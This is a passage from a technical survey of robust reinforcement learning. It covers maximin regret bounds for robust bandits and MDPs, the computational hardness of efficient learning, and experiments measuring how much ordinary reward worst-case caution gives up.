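For a finite class with finitely many observations, RUE is such an estimator, so only the coefficient matters. A coefficient that shrinks like 1/ln(1/ε) would make a class unlearnable in this sense. Regret of order T/ln T might still be possible, but the average loss would then fall very slowly.

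To prove the second result, Appel and Kosoy let nature choose, for each model, the allowed behavior closest to a single misleading estimate. The agent then has trouble telling the models apart, although they require different actions. The resulting lower bound on regret is well below the upper bound. The table omits constants, logarithms and the effect of estimation.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound | Regret after a million rounds |
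|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None from this theorem | At most 1,000 |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 1,000 to 32,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 32,000 to 100,000 |

A designer can therefore use the theory to determine whether a class is learnable, but not how many rounds learning takes for the slower rates. For ordinary models, the upper and lower bounds nearly match.

### A better bound for linear bandits

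For Kosoy's linear problems, Appel and Kosoy prove that the coefficient is at most

16·(1/sine + 1)·R·√(WZ)·ε·ln(1/ε).

The estimator's limit β is of order Z, up to logarithms, so the main theorem gives a regret of order

Z·(1/sine + 1)·R·√(WT).

This is Kosoy's bound with Z in place of Z². The medical example from the first section has five unknown constants, each of which takes up two dimensions in Kosoy's representation, so Z = 10 and the bound is 10 times smaller. The number of rounds needed for a given average regret falls by a factor of 100. Kosoy and Pathak point out that linear robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits, where regret of order √T is unavoidable, so the bound's dependence on T cannot be improved except by logarithmic factors.

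### Learning a robust MDP

When Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to a robust MDP, each action is a policy for a whole episode. With ten states, ten steps and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, so the agent cannot try them one by one. It also cannot learn the full uncertainty sets, because they can have any convex shape, so no finite list of numbers describes them all.

They get around this with much simpler models. For each state s and step, such a model recommends one action and makes a single claim about it,

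E[r + f(s′)] ≥ c,

where f assigns a number to each possible next state s′ and c is a constant. It allows anything to happen after any other action.

The robust Bellman equation shows why this is enough. If c is the robust value of s, f(s′) is the robust value of the next state, and the recommended action is the maximin choice, then the claim is true in every environment that the original robust MDP allows. It also guarantees the same maximin value, because an agent that follows the recommendations gets at least c from each state onwards. The agent therefore only has to learn the inequalities that support the best guarantee.

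Appel and Kosoy construct a special market for these models, with β of order HS². For a modified measure of distance, the coefficient is at most 2√(2(HSA + 1))·ε. If we put both into the main theorem and ignore constants and logarithms, we get

T·√(HSA)·√(HS²/T) = H√(S³AT).

This assumes that the original robust MDP is *1-bounded*, meaning that in at least one environment it allows, the expected total of remaining rewards never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does.

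### How do the bounds compare?

V-OL's bound allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total can be as high as H. To compare the two, we divide V-OL's bound by H, which gives H(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The new bound is smaller when

H√(S³AT) < H(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), or T > S⁷A.

For ten states and four actions, this takes 4 × 10⁷ episodes. At that point, both bounds give an average regret of H/S² per episode, which is 0.1 for H = 10. Until then, V-OL has the better guarantee. It is also much easier to run, since Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. The new bound is more useful when the designer needs a small average regret, or when episodes are so long that H exceeds S², because then neither bound falls below the maximum reward of 1 until after the two cross.

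Two papers from 2026 return to Tian and colleagues' game and use a stricter measure, *empirical Nash-value regret*, which equals hindsight regret when the opponent's policy is fixed. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that adapts to how much the opponent changes. Its regret is of order √T if the opponent rarely switches policy, and T^(2/3) in the worst case. Liu and colleagues achieve a regret of order

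S√(H³AT)

against any opponent. Assuming that this bound also allows a reward of up to 1 per step, we again divide by H. The table gives the average regret per episode implied by each bound for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| 4 × 10⁷ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
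| 10¹⁰ | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.00063 |

The bound of Liu and colleagues is smaller than Appel and Kosoy's by a factor of √(HS), which is 10 here. It has the same form as the bound Lim and colleagues proved in 2013 for a learner that already knew the uncertainty sets. There is little room for further improvement, because an ordinary MDP is a game in which the opponent has no choices, so a bound that holds for all these games can't be smaller than the best possible bound for MDPs. Tian and colleagues give the best possible rate for MDPs as √(H³SAT). If the papers count states in the same way, the bound can improve by at most a factor of √S.

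## Can robust learning be done in practical computing time?

A regret bound limits how many rounds an agent needs to learn, but not how long it must compute between rounds. The bound for Estimations to Decisions depends only on the logarithm of the number of models, but the algorithm has to process the models individually. In every round, it finds a distribution over actions that performs well against every weighting of the remaining models, which requires each model's maximin value. Its estimator also updates one bettor per model.

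This is easy with a thousand models. But Appel and Kosoy handle an infinite class by approximating it with a finite one, and for linear problems, their bound on the number of models this takes is

(4·(1/sine + 1)·RZ/ε² + 1)^Z.

The medical example has Z = 10. Even if the sine and R are both 1, the bound for ε = 0.01 is about 10⁵⁹ models. The natural logarithm of this number is only 136, so the regret bound is still reasonable, but no computer could store the bettors' wealth.

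### What counts as efficient?

Kosoy and Pathak consider families of problems, where a list of parameters such as the dimensions and the reward function describes each problem. Let ℓ be the length of this description. They call a learner *computationally efficient* if

- its running time is at most polynomial in ℓ and T, and
- its regret is at most a polynomial in ℓ times T^(1−α), for some constant α > 0.

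Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would not be enough, because a learner could then postpone a slow calculation. Suppose it takes 2^ℓ steps to calculate a good arm. The learner can play an arbitrary arm for the first 2^ℓ rounds and do the calculation afterwards. By then T is so large that 2^ℓ steps count as polynomial in T, and the regret from the early rounds no longer grows. But for ℓ = 50, the learner plays an arbitrary arm for about 10¹⁵ rounds. The second condition rules this out, because the regret at T = 2^ℓ is of order T, and no polynomial in ℓ makes up for the missing factor of 2^(αℓ).

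### A bandit made of balls

Kosoy and Pathak find an efficient learner for one kind of linear robust bandit. Each arm x is a point in a ball, and so is each outcome y. The reward is a·x + b·y, where the learner knows the vectors a and b. A hypothesis restricts the mean outcome m of each arm by affine constraints,

Cm + Bx + d = 0,

where the learner does not know the matrices B and C or the vector d. Nature can choose any distribution over outcomes whose mean satisfies the constraints.

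For example, let the arm be a number x from −1 to 1 and the outcome a point (u, v) in a disc of radius 1, with a reward of u + v. Under the true hypothesis, the mean of u is 0.6x and v is limited only by the disc. If the learner plays x = 1, the mean of u is 0.6, and nature can lower the mean of v to −0.8, where the point reaches the edge of the disc. The learner is therefore guaranteed an expected reward of at least −0.2, which is the maximin value.

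The constraints also must not be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes, as some lines in the previous section were. If a point satisfies the constraints but lies outside the ball, its distance to the ball must be at least τ times its distance to the nearest allowed mean, for some fixed τ between 0 and 1. When the constraints describe a line through a disc of radius 1, the part of the line inside the disc must be at least 2τ long. In the example, that part is never shorter than 1.6, so τ can be 0.8.

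### Learning with an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak first give a simpler algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3). After rescaling both balls to radius 1, they join each arm and mean outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, m). The constraints are linear in w, so all the vectors that satisfy them lie in a flat subspace. Without noise, every new mean outcome would reveal a direction in this subspace. With noise, no single observation is certain, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it treats as possible:

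all w with g(w) ≤ 1, where g(w) = wᵀK⁻¹w.

The matrix K sets the ellipsoid's shape, which is long in directions the learner has observed and thin in the others. At first it is a tiny ball of radius 1/√n, where n is the length of a block of rounds. In each block, the learner does the following:

1. For each arm x, list the guessed means, which are the points m in the outcome ball for which (1, x, m) lies in the ellipsoid.
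2. If some arm has no guessed means, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its guessed means.
3. Play this arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the vector w̄ for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, add w̄w̄ᵀ to K, which stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, change nothing.

Step 2 is optimistic because the ellipsoid covers little beyond what nature has already done. The learner therefore assumes that nature has few options and overestimates what each arm guarantees. If nature always sets v to 0.5 in the example, the learner never finds out that v could be −0.8, but this doesn't hurt its performance.

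If a block leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, its average outcome was among the guessed means, so the reward was at least the worst case the learner had calculated. With high probability, the ellipsoid stays within about 1/√n of the true subspace, so that worst case is at most about 1/√n below the maximin value. The block's regret is therefore at most about √n, and the total regret over all such blocks is at most about T/√n.

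A block that changes the ellipsoid can add as much as n to the regret, but there are few such blocks because each update more than doubles the determinant of K, which can happen only about log n times for a given number of dimensions. The total regret is of order n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3).

### From T^(2/3) to √T

The fixed block length is wasteful, because a learner doesn't need ten thousand rounds to notice that an arm is doing terribly. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. (They report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement when given their notes.)

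It replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty. The score of arm x is

min over y in the outcome ball of {a·x + b·y + λ·g(1, x, y)},

so nature may choose any outcome, but the score charges more for outcomes unlike those seen so far. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recalculates the average outcome after every round. The block ends once n·g(w̄) reaches 1, where n is now the number of rounds in the block so far. If g(w̄) is 0.1, this takes 10 rounds, and if it is 0.001, it takes 1,000. The learner then adds n·w̄w̄ᵀ to K, so longer blocks count for more.

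With high probability, the regret of a block is at most about λ·n·g(w̄) + n/λ. The stopping rule keeps the first term below 4λ however long the block lasts, and there are only about log T blocks. The total is of order λ + T/λ, so the best choice of λ is about √T. With q = 1 + d_X + d_D, where d_X and d_D are the dimensions of the arms and outcomes, the regret is of order

q·(1 + (1 + 1/τ)²·|b|²·d_D)·√T,

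ignoring logarithms and a term that vanishes as T grows. The learner does not need to know τ, but a small τ is expensive. The factor (1 + 1/τ)² is 4 for τ = 1 and 121 for τ = 0.1. Appel and Kosoy's slower algorithm does better in this respect, since its bound grows only linearly with 1/sine, a closely related quantity.

The constants in the regret bound are also large. For two-dimensional arms and outcomes, with τ = 1, |b| = 1 and a = 0, the explicit bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 220 billion rounds. The algorithm may well learn much faster than its proof guarantees, but Kosoy and Pathak do not test this.

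The hard part of both algorithms is choosing the arm, because the learner has to maximize a minimum over outcomes. As with the KL balls in the section on planning, duality turns the inner minimization into a maximization, here over a vector z. The learner can then search for the arm x and the vector z together. The objective contains products of x and z, so ordinary convex optimization doesn't apply. But a ball of any dimension can be described by one quadratic constraint, so the √T algorithm's problem has only six constraints. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 that such problems can be solved in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy, when the number of constraints is fixed.

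### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak prove that each of the following changes rules out an efficient learner, unless randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP:

- The outcomes form a simplex (the set of probability vectors) instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
- The matrix C depends linearly on the arm.

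The first change is probably the most important in practice, because the possible mean outcomes form a simplex when there are finitely many outcomes and a hypothesis constrains their probabilities, as in the medical example. Learning is easy if instead the arms form a simplex and the outcomes a ball. Randomizing over the corners of the simplex is at least as good as playing any arm between them, so the learner only has to consider the d_X + 1 corners and can use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits.

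The proof for the cube starts with a graph of n vertices and m edges. An arm assigns a number x_i between −1 and 1 to each vertex i. An outcome has one coordinate for each edge and an extra coordinate s, and it lies in a ball of radius 1. The reward is s. The hypothesis says that the mean coordinate for an edge between i and j is (x_i − x_j)/(4m). Nature then makes s as low as the ball allows, so the arm guarantees

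−√(1 − Σ(x_i − x_j)²/(16m²)), summed over all edges.

The larger the differences across edges, the less nature can lower s. The sum is convex in each x_i, so some best arm has every x_i equal to 1 or −1. Such an arm splits the vertices into two groups, and each edge adds 4 to the sum if it connects the groups and 0 if it doesn't. In a triangle, the best arm separates one vertex from the other two, which cuts two edges and guarantees about −0.972, while putting all the vertices in one group guarantees −1. Finding the best arm therefore means finding the split that cuts the most edges, which is the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT. If the arms formed a ball, the same maximization would be a routine eigenvector calculation.

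Planning is therefore hard even when the learner knows the hypothesis. To extend the result to learning, Kosoy and Pathak use an efficient learner as a planner. They simulate the learner and always give it the worst outcome that the known hypothesis allows. After polynomially many rounds, its average regret is small, so the arm it played in a randomly chosen round is probably close to the best one.

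Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. In another of their examples, each hypothesis corresponds to a secret group of k people, and each arm is a guess at the group. The outcome assigns each pair of people a number between 0 and 1. The number is always 1 for pairs within the secret group, and nature chooses the numbers for all other pairs. The reward is the average number over the pairs in the guessed group. Planning is easy because a learner that knows the secret group can guess it and earn 1.

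Suppose nature shows the same outcome in every round, with a 1 for each pair of friends in some social network and a 0 for every other pair. If the network contains k people who are all friends with each other, they could be the secret group, so the maximin value of 1 is a fair target. To earn it, the learner has to find such a group, which is the NP-complete CLIQUE problem. The learner sees the whole network in the first round, so it has enough data to find the group but lacks a fast way to do it.

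### Robust MDPs

These results leave open whether agents can learn robust MDPs efficiently. Robust value iteration makes planning easy for standard rectangular sets, but the secret-group example shows that learning can still be hard. Planning is NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets, but this does not by itself show that learning is hard, because using a learner as a planner requires a fast way to calculate nature's worst response. In the Hamiltonian cycle example from the section on planning, that calculation is the hard part. The agent there has no decisions to make, so it has no maximin regret and nothing to learn.

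In 2025, Appel and Kosoy asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve maximin regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. Nobody seems to have found one yet. The table shows the closest results and omits the other factors where they are not given.

| Algorithm | What the agent sees | Regret | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, V-OL | Own rewards and states | T^(2/3) | Yes |
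| *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* | Own rewards and states | √(kT) for k policy switches by the opponent, T^(2/3) at worst | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | Own rewards and states | √T | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Own rewards and states | √T | No |
| Tian and colleagues, Q-OL | Also the opponent's actions | √(H⁵AA′ST), for A′ opponent actions | Yes |

Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for every table of predicted future losses on a fine grid. With two states at each of ten steps, there are about 10¹¹⁹ tables over a million episodes. In November 2026, they still listed a polynomial-time version as an open problem.

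They also explain why the fast algorithms do no better than T^(2/3). V-OL and similar algorithms estimate the value of each state separately. If a state's rewards fall, old data keep its estimate too high for a while, as with the averaging estimator in the previous section, and decisions at earlier steps then rely on rewards that are no longer available. Forgetting old data faster helps, but makes the estimates noisier. Liu and colleagues prove that one such algorithm, which restarts its estimates on a fixed schedule, cannot do better than T^(2/3) in the worst case, even if the opponent changes its policy only once. Restarting when the opponent seems to have changed avoids the problem if changes are rare. Their proof leaves open whether a different kind of fast algorithm could do better.

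The two √T results in the table also use different benchmarks. Appel and Kosoy's nature can respond to the agent's current action, whereas Liu and colleagues' opponent chooses at the same time as the agent. In the locked-route example, the maximin value is 0 if nature chooses after seeing the robot's choice and 0.5 if it chooses without seeing it. Appel and Kosoy's bound therefore doesn't guarantee 0.5 in the second case. For games with a single state, their weaker benchmark is the reward that a deterministic player could guarantee. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) shows that regret against this benchmark can be limited to logarithmic growth in T, at a rate that depends on the game.

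If the agent sees the opponent's actions, it can estimate the transition rule for every pair of actions, which makes the problem much easier. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for this case. For finitely many states, Tian and colleagues translate its regret bound as √(H⁴S³A³A′³T) and improve on it with Q-OL. With ten states, ten steps and four actions each, the average regret falls to 1 per episode after about 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes under the older bound and 1.6 × 10⁷ under the newer one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The choice of benchmark still matters, because Tian and colleagues report that low hindsight regret is computationally hard to achieve even when the agent sees everything the opponent does.

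Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural to assume that the agent sees nature's choices. In a robust MDP, nature chooses a whole probability distribution. The parcel robot sees whether someone blocked its way through the lobby, but not how likely that was.

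## How much ordinary reward does worst-case caution give up?

Even with unlimited samples and computing time to find it, a robust policy gives up some reward because it prepares for environments that may never occur. In a benign environment, a less cautious policy would earn more. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) calls this loss the *price of robustness*, a term from Bertsimas and Sim. It is the robust policy's regret in the nominal environment, P₀.

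### How the loss grows with the set

In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0.6 and a risky one with a nominal value of 0.8, an agent guarding against a total variation ball around the risky action switches to the safe one at radius σ = 0.2. In the nominal environment, the agent gives up no reward below that radius and 0.2 above it, however large the ball becomes. At σ = 0.21, the switch raises the guarantee only from 0.59 to 0.60. A policy for many states involves many such choices, with switches at different radii, so its total loss tends to grow more gradually.

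If the uncertainty set contains P₀, a robust policy earns at least the maximin value under P₀, so it gives up at most the difference between the best nominal reward and that value. For average reward and total variation balls, the bound of Yang and colleagues described earlier limits this difference to at most σH₀.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* reports both sides of the trade for rectangular sets of three sizes, on a scale where the best nominal reward is 100:

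| Size of set | Nominal reward given up | Worst-case reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Large | 2.19 | 1.16 |

The robust policy gave up roughly two to five times as much reward in the nominal environment as it gained in the worst one. With sets built from shared factors, the robust and ordinary policies had the same nominal reward and the same worst-case reward.

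### How large should the set be?

Planning for a small set of environments keeps the loss of ordinary reward low, but the guarantee covers only those environments. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a set with a small radius was enough for a simulated one-legged robot when the test noise was low. With four times as much noise, the smallest radius gave poor results, and a radius 20 to 50 times larger restored performance.

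An uncertainty set can be useful for training even if it poorly describes what may happen, so good performance doesn't show that the set is large enough. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) tried 26 set sizes on a general optimization problem, the largest containing 99% of the training data. The sets whose solutions did well on new data contained no training points, so their formal guarantees covered none of the observed cases. In a coordination game from *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), training with a radius of only 0.1 raised the average return under a shift of 0.4 from 0.037 to 0.214, and doubling the radius raised it only to 0.254.

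*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) treats choosing the size of the uncertainty set as a tradeoff between *miscoverage*, the chance that the outcome falls outside the set, and the regret from making the set too large. A designer can estimate both from past outcomes if future outcomes come from the same distribution, but not if an opponent may change its behavior.

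*The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes another approach, *robust satisficing*, which starts from an acceptable reward and looks for the largest set of environments over which some policy still achieves it. In the example above, a target of 0.65 leads to the risky action, which meets the target up to σ = 0.15. An acceptable reward may be easier to choose than a radius, but the resulting set is not guaranteed to contain the real environment. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that little theory exists to guide the choice of set, and suggests training policies for several kinds of set and comparing them in test environments.

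### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues measured what caution gains and loses in a *trap bandit*, where one arm succeeds with probability 0.7, the other succeeds with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1% and that each run lasts 100 rounds. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is then worth an average of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the 0.3 arm. In a safe world, pulling the 0.3 arm instead of the 0.7 arm loses an average of 0.4 per pull.

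The worst-case agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is risky. It values each arm according to the less favorable of the two kinds of world. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, and that probability may be right or badly wrong. All the agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always choose the arm with the highest estimated value. Regret is relative to the best policy for the true world.

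| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Worst-case | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In the mostly risky setting, the median worst-case agent pulled the trapped arm once. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times. It probably stopped only after a catastrophe, since 100 pulls have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with probability equal to the agent's current belief that the arm is the best, hardly helped. Its median regret under the same prior was 595.2.

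In the mostly safe setting, the median worst-case agent chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. The percentiles make the Bayesian agent look better than it is here, because they leave out the 1% of worlds that are risky. If it loses about 610 in those worlds, as in the other setting, its average regret rises by about 6 but is still far below the worst-case agent's 39.6.

The experiment shows how a bad prior can cause harm, but not how often priors are this bad. Once a Bayesian knows which arm is better, it expects that arm to earn 0.7 − 10β, where β is its probability that the world is risky, which is below 0.3 when β exceeds 4%. The hand-picked priors of 1% and 99% lie on either side of this threshold. A Bayesian with a prior of 50% would therefore have been about as cautious as the worst-case agent, with similar results in both settings. With only two arms and two kinds of world, the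 experiment also can't show whether a designer could write down a suitable set for a complicated environment.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear in the number of rounds. In a safe world, the worst-case agent loses 0.4 per round because it keeps playing the worse arm, which behaves the same in safe and risky worlds and so gives no evidence about the trap. Suppose another agent identified the better arm, played it until the first catastrophe, and then switched for good. It would lose about 960 on average in a risky world, however long it ran, and almost nothing in a safe one. The cautious agent's loss in a safe world exceeds 960 after 2,400 rounds. Caution is therefore easier to justify in a run of 100 rounds than in a very long one, unless the agent cannot survive the catastrophe.

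### Experiments on larger control tasks

Many larger tests use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The usual non-robust baseline is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained several agents for 1.5 million steps and then changed physical properties such as mass, friction and gravity. The next table gives their average returns before these changes.

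| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |
| PPO with randomized physics | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 |
| M2TD3, a maximin method | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 |
| PolyGRAD, non-robust | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 |
| AD-RRL, robust | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 |

The fairest comparisons are between methods that share an algorithm. AD-RRL is a robust version of PolyGRAD, which trains on trajectories generated by a learned model. AD-RRL steers this model toward trajectories with low rewards. Its nominal return was 2% lower than PolyGRAD's on Hopper and 6% and 25% higher on the other two robots. Randomizing the physics lowered PPO's nominal return by 23% on Hopper but raised it on Walker. Many of these differences are uncertain, with standard errors of several hundred points of return.

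AD-RRL usually did best after the physical changes, though it too deteriorated under extreme ones. It outperformed both M2TD3 and PPO with randomized physics. Foffano and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as surprisingly stable.

By definition, no policy can outperform the best nominal policy in the nominal environment. So when robust training raises the nominal return, ordinary training must have failed to find the optimal policy. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) also finds that training with disturbances may improve performance in an undisturbed test. The difference in nominal return that experiments measure therefore combines the reward given up for caution with the effect of the training method, which may raise or lower the return.

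*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) compared PPO with three robust versions that use KL balls of radius σ. One keeps σ at 1 throughout training, another draws σ at random up to 1, and the third ("self-paced") adjusts σ during training. In the tests below, each physical parameter changed at random by up to 10% (first number) or 50% (second number).

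| Training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,468 / 386 | 1,625 / 611 | 133 / 127 | 1,083 / 416 |
| Fixed radius | 1,517 / 478 | 477 / 293 | 132 / 128 | 529 / 267 |
| Random radius | 1,717 / 448 | 642 / 368 | 144 / 132 | 540 / 313 |
| Self-paced | 2,339 / 935 | 2,015 / 636 | 216 / 215 | 1,280 / 474 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, training with a fixed radius gave lower returns than ordinary PPO under every perturbation in the study, including sensor and action noise. Satheesh and colleagues attribute such failures to instability and excessive pessimism. But with DDPG, another standard algorithm, a fixed radius improved Hopper's return under all the physical changes.

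The sets may be part of the problem. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so each state and action has only one possible next state. As the section on planning explains, a KL ball cannot change an outcome that is certain to happen, so no radius covers a robot with a heavier leg. If the next state is worth v, the expression inside the dual is v − λσ, and the correct λ is 0. The method estimates λ with a neural network, and any estimate above 0 lowers the value. The guarantee for a KL ball therefore does not explain the improvements from self-paced training.

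Protection against false observations can also reduce ordinary reward. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) reports that, on HalfCheetah without any attack, PPO averaged a reward of 5,275 and three robust versions averaged between 3,952 and 4,320, a loss of 18% to 25%. In contrast, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) found almost no such loss in small language models trained to use software tools. Training on randomly perturbed examples raised accuracy on one class of perturbed tasks from 18.8% to 31.2%, while accuracy on unperturbed tasks stayed at about 64%. Models trained only on other kinds of perturbation reached just 23.0% on the same perturbed tasks, so the benefit depended largely on anticipating the right kind.

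Robust training often reduces the damage from a change without preventing it. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025), mild changes to how simulated robots could move reduced a robust agent's score by 19%, from 67.4 to 54.4, while the scores of two other methods fell by more than half. Mild changes to the robots' bodies reduced the robust agent's score by 42%.

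### Recovering some of the lost reward

A designer can sometimes gain ordinary reward without weakening any guarantee, but only when several policies tie for the best worst-case value. Grand-Clément shows that some of the tied policies can do needlessly badly outside the worst case. In an example from *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and both actions are worth nothing, so a maximin agent may choose either. But if ξ is 0.25 and γ is 0.9, always taking the second action is worth 4.50, compared with 2.90 for the first. The paper gives an algorithm that finds a maximin policy no other policy improves on across the whole set of possible environments, with little more computation than robust value iteration.

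**Shrinking the set.** Sun, Qi and Shen, in *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, distinguish between two reasons for a large set. The environment may really vary, or the designer may not know it yet. Data can justify a smaller set only in the second case. Their agent has a list of candidate transition rules for each step of an episode, and it repeats the following procedure:

1. For each step, find the state and action with the most data.
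2. Remove each candidate whose predictions there differ too much from the observed frequencies.
3. Compute the best worst-case policy for the remaining candidates.
4. Follow this policy for one episode and add the new data.

Step 2 limits the sum of the absolute differences in probability to √(4S′ ln(3HT/δ)/N), where S′ is the number of possible next states, N is the number of observations and δ is the allowed chance of error. With S′ = 10, H = 10 steps, T = 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the limit is about √(532/N). The sum can't exceed 2, so the agent keeps every candidate until it has at least 133 observations. After 10,000 observations, the limit is 0.23.

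With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rule stays in the set throughout. When it does, the guarantee computed for each episode holds, and regret relative to the best policy for the true environment grows more slowly than T. The guarantee does not cover environments missing from the original list, or an environment that changes to match a candidate the agent has already removed.

The agent must also collect informative data. Sun and colleagues assume that a candidate close to the truth for one state and action is also fairly close for all the others at the same step. The trap bandit violates this assumption because the worse arm is the same in the safe and risky worlds, and only the better arm differs. A cautious agent there could pull the worse arm forever without narrowing its set of candidates.

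**Training for several sizes.** The self-paced method of Satheesh and colleagues raises the radius toward a target but holds it back while robustness is expensive. It uses the average λ as a measure of how much value a slightly larger radius would cost. The radius settles at a distance of about

γ·(average λ)/(2α(1−γ))

below the target, where α controls how strongly the method favors the target. For γ = 0.9, an average λ of 0.1 and α = 1, the shortfall is 0.45, so an agent with a target of 1 ends up training for a radius of 0.55. This weakens the guarantee at the target radius. A larger α reduces the shortfall but brings back the difficulties of training with a large radius. The method doesn't always win, either. With DDPG on Hopper, drawing the radius at random did better under every change in physics.

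*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) instead trains several policies, none of which is worse than another against every attack, and lets the agent choose among them after deployment. This can recover reward when attacks are mild. But the agent is no longer assured of worst-case performance in each episode, because an opponent can behave well until the agent settles on a less protective policy and then attack.

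**Mixing average and worst-case reward.** *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) replaces the worst case with an average over the set under a prior, which gives up the worst-case guarantee altogether. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps part of it by maximizing

(1 − w)·(average return) + w·(average return in the worst models),

where the second average might cover the worst 5% of models and w is between 0 and 1. Rarer models can still be disastrous, and the designer again needs a prior to say which models make up the worst 5%. In Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, the compromise is to train on a collection of simulated environments and sample the more harmful ones more often. The agent's protection then depends on what the collection contains.

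The weight w can be hard to choose because a small change in it can switch the agent from one extreme to the other. Suppose an agent in the trap bandit knows which arm is better and thinks there is a 1% chance that the world is risky. The better arm earns 0.3 more than the worse arm on average but 9.6 less in the worst case. If the mixed objective uses the single worst model, the agent plays the better arm when w is below 3% and the worse arm when w is above 3%.

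A floor on the worst-case reward avoids this jump. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) maximizes the expected return subject to such a floor. Lowering the trap-bandit agent's floor from the maximin value of 0.3 to 0 lets it play the better arm about 3% of the time, which raises its average reward only from 0.300 to 0.309.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to agents with perturbed observations. Their method increases the weight on robustness when the policy violates the floor and reduces it otherwise, so the designer chooses a minimum reward instead of a weight. But the true worst case is too expensive to compute during training, so the method relies on upper bounds on the gap between nominal and worst-case reward. One of these is

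2R/(1−γ)² × (average change in the action probabilities),

where R is the largest possible reward per step and total variation measures the change under attack. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first factor is 20,000, while the gap can never exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if attacks change the action probabilities by less than 0.005 on average. It can still guide training, but a policy trained this way may fall below its floor.
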